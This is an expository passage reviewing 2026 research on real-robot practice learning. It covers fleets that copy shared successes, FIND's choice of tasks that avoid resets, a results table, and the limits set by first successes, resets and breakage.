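*Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) removes the corrections from the final stage. It describes up to 96 robots that share their successful attempts and train by copying them. When a robot fails, the system takes up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the end of the attempt and searches the shared successes for similar moments. It then trains more often on what the successful robots did in those moments.

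The policy's success rate at packing a phone and its accessories into a box rose from 79.2 to 98.3 percent. The researchers tested the policy 120 times on two robots that had contributed no data. People operating the robots remotely succeeded at the same task 75 percent of the time.

Choosing which successes to copy mattered a great deal. With 16 robots, the full method reached 86.7 percent, but without the search for relevant moments it reached 64.2 percent, well below the starting policy. Practice with only eight robots also made the policy worse on this task and on assembling a stool, perhaps because eight robots produced too few successes to cover the ways they failed. Training on a robot's own experience can therefore make its policy worse, even when people have removed the failures.

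Both systems need people to reset the scene before the next attempt. FIND, by Fang, Li and colleagues (2026, *Find Something You Can't Do*), avoids most resets by choosing a task that can start from where the last attempt ended. If a cube is in the bowl, the robot can practise taking it out. The eight tasks form four pairs like putting the cube in and taking it out.

Among the tasks currently possible, FIND is most likely to choose those with the lowest recent success rates. Given three tasks with rates of 90, 50 and 20 percent, it would choose them with probabilities of about 7, 36 and 57 percent. A vision-language model compares images from before and after each attempt to determine whether the attempt succeeded, and its results matched human judgments on all 100 test pairs. The average success rate rose from 55 to 71.9 percent.

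In a typical six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts and a person had to rearrange the scene 30 times. In 21 of these cases the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes.

### First successes, resets and breakages

All of these robots could already do much of what they practised.

| Practice on real robots | Before practice | After practice | Amount of practice | Human help during practice |
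|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing blocks | 62–63% | 87–88% | About 20 hours, 3 or 4 robots | Resets |
| Pushing a banana | 63% | 85% | About 8 hours, 2 robots | Resets |
| Eight shop and kitchen tasks | 0.88 | 0.95 | 4 hours, 16 robots | Corrections |
| Packing a phone | 79.2% | 98.3% | 96 robots | Resets, success labels |
| FIND's eight tasks | 55% | 71.9% | 456 attempts in a typical 6-hour run | Occasional rearranging |

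Fang and colleagues explicitly assume that practice "refines existing behaviors rather than discovering them from scratch". Without this assumption, FIND's rule would keep giving the highest priority to a task the robot never completes, even though every attempt earns the same reward of zero. The fleet that copies successes is also limited, because it has nothing to copy until one robot succeeds.

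The wait for a first success depends on how many steps the robot must discover at once. At the roughly 76 attempts an hour that FIND's robot made, random moves would open the five-step latch after about 13 hours on average, but a ten-step latch would take about 19 months. A reward for each correct step would make the wait much shorter, which is why an accurate steps-to-go estimate is so valuable. The designers can also supply the first success as a demonstration, but then the task is no longer missing from the data.

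Task-free exploration generally needs more attempts because it has to prepare for every possible reward, but its data can be used for tasks nobody had specified when the agent collected them. Practice data are more specialised, although Ghasemipour and colleagues observed that practising one kind of block instruction also improved performance on the others.

Both kinds of collection need resets. As Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, a program can restore a simulated scene, but restoring a real one takes physical work. FIND's approach works when one task undoes another, but some tasks, such as cutting up a fruit, cannot be undone.

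The robot must also be able to fail without doing much damage. An operator can replace a fallen block in a few seconds, but a broken glass or a jammed door may end the practice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety while the robot acts. These risks favour practising in simulation when someone can build a good enough copy of the task. *RESET* (2026) describes a way to build such a copy from a single real demonstration. The system replays the demonstration in the copy to check it, then language-model agents repeatedly revise the robot's program there. Three other robots learned the same skills in the shared copy without demonstrations of their own. The original demonstration still had to show the task being completed.

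When no such demonstration exists, exploration could find the first success and practice could make it reliable, as LEXA showed in the simulated kitchen. The robot models of 2026 have much better starting skills and ways of judging success, but in these experiments people chose the tasks, and the robots could already partly perform them.
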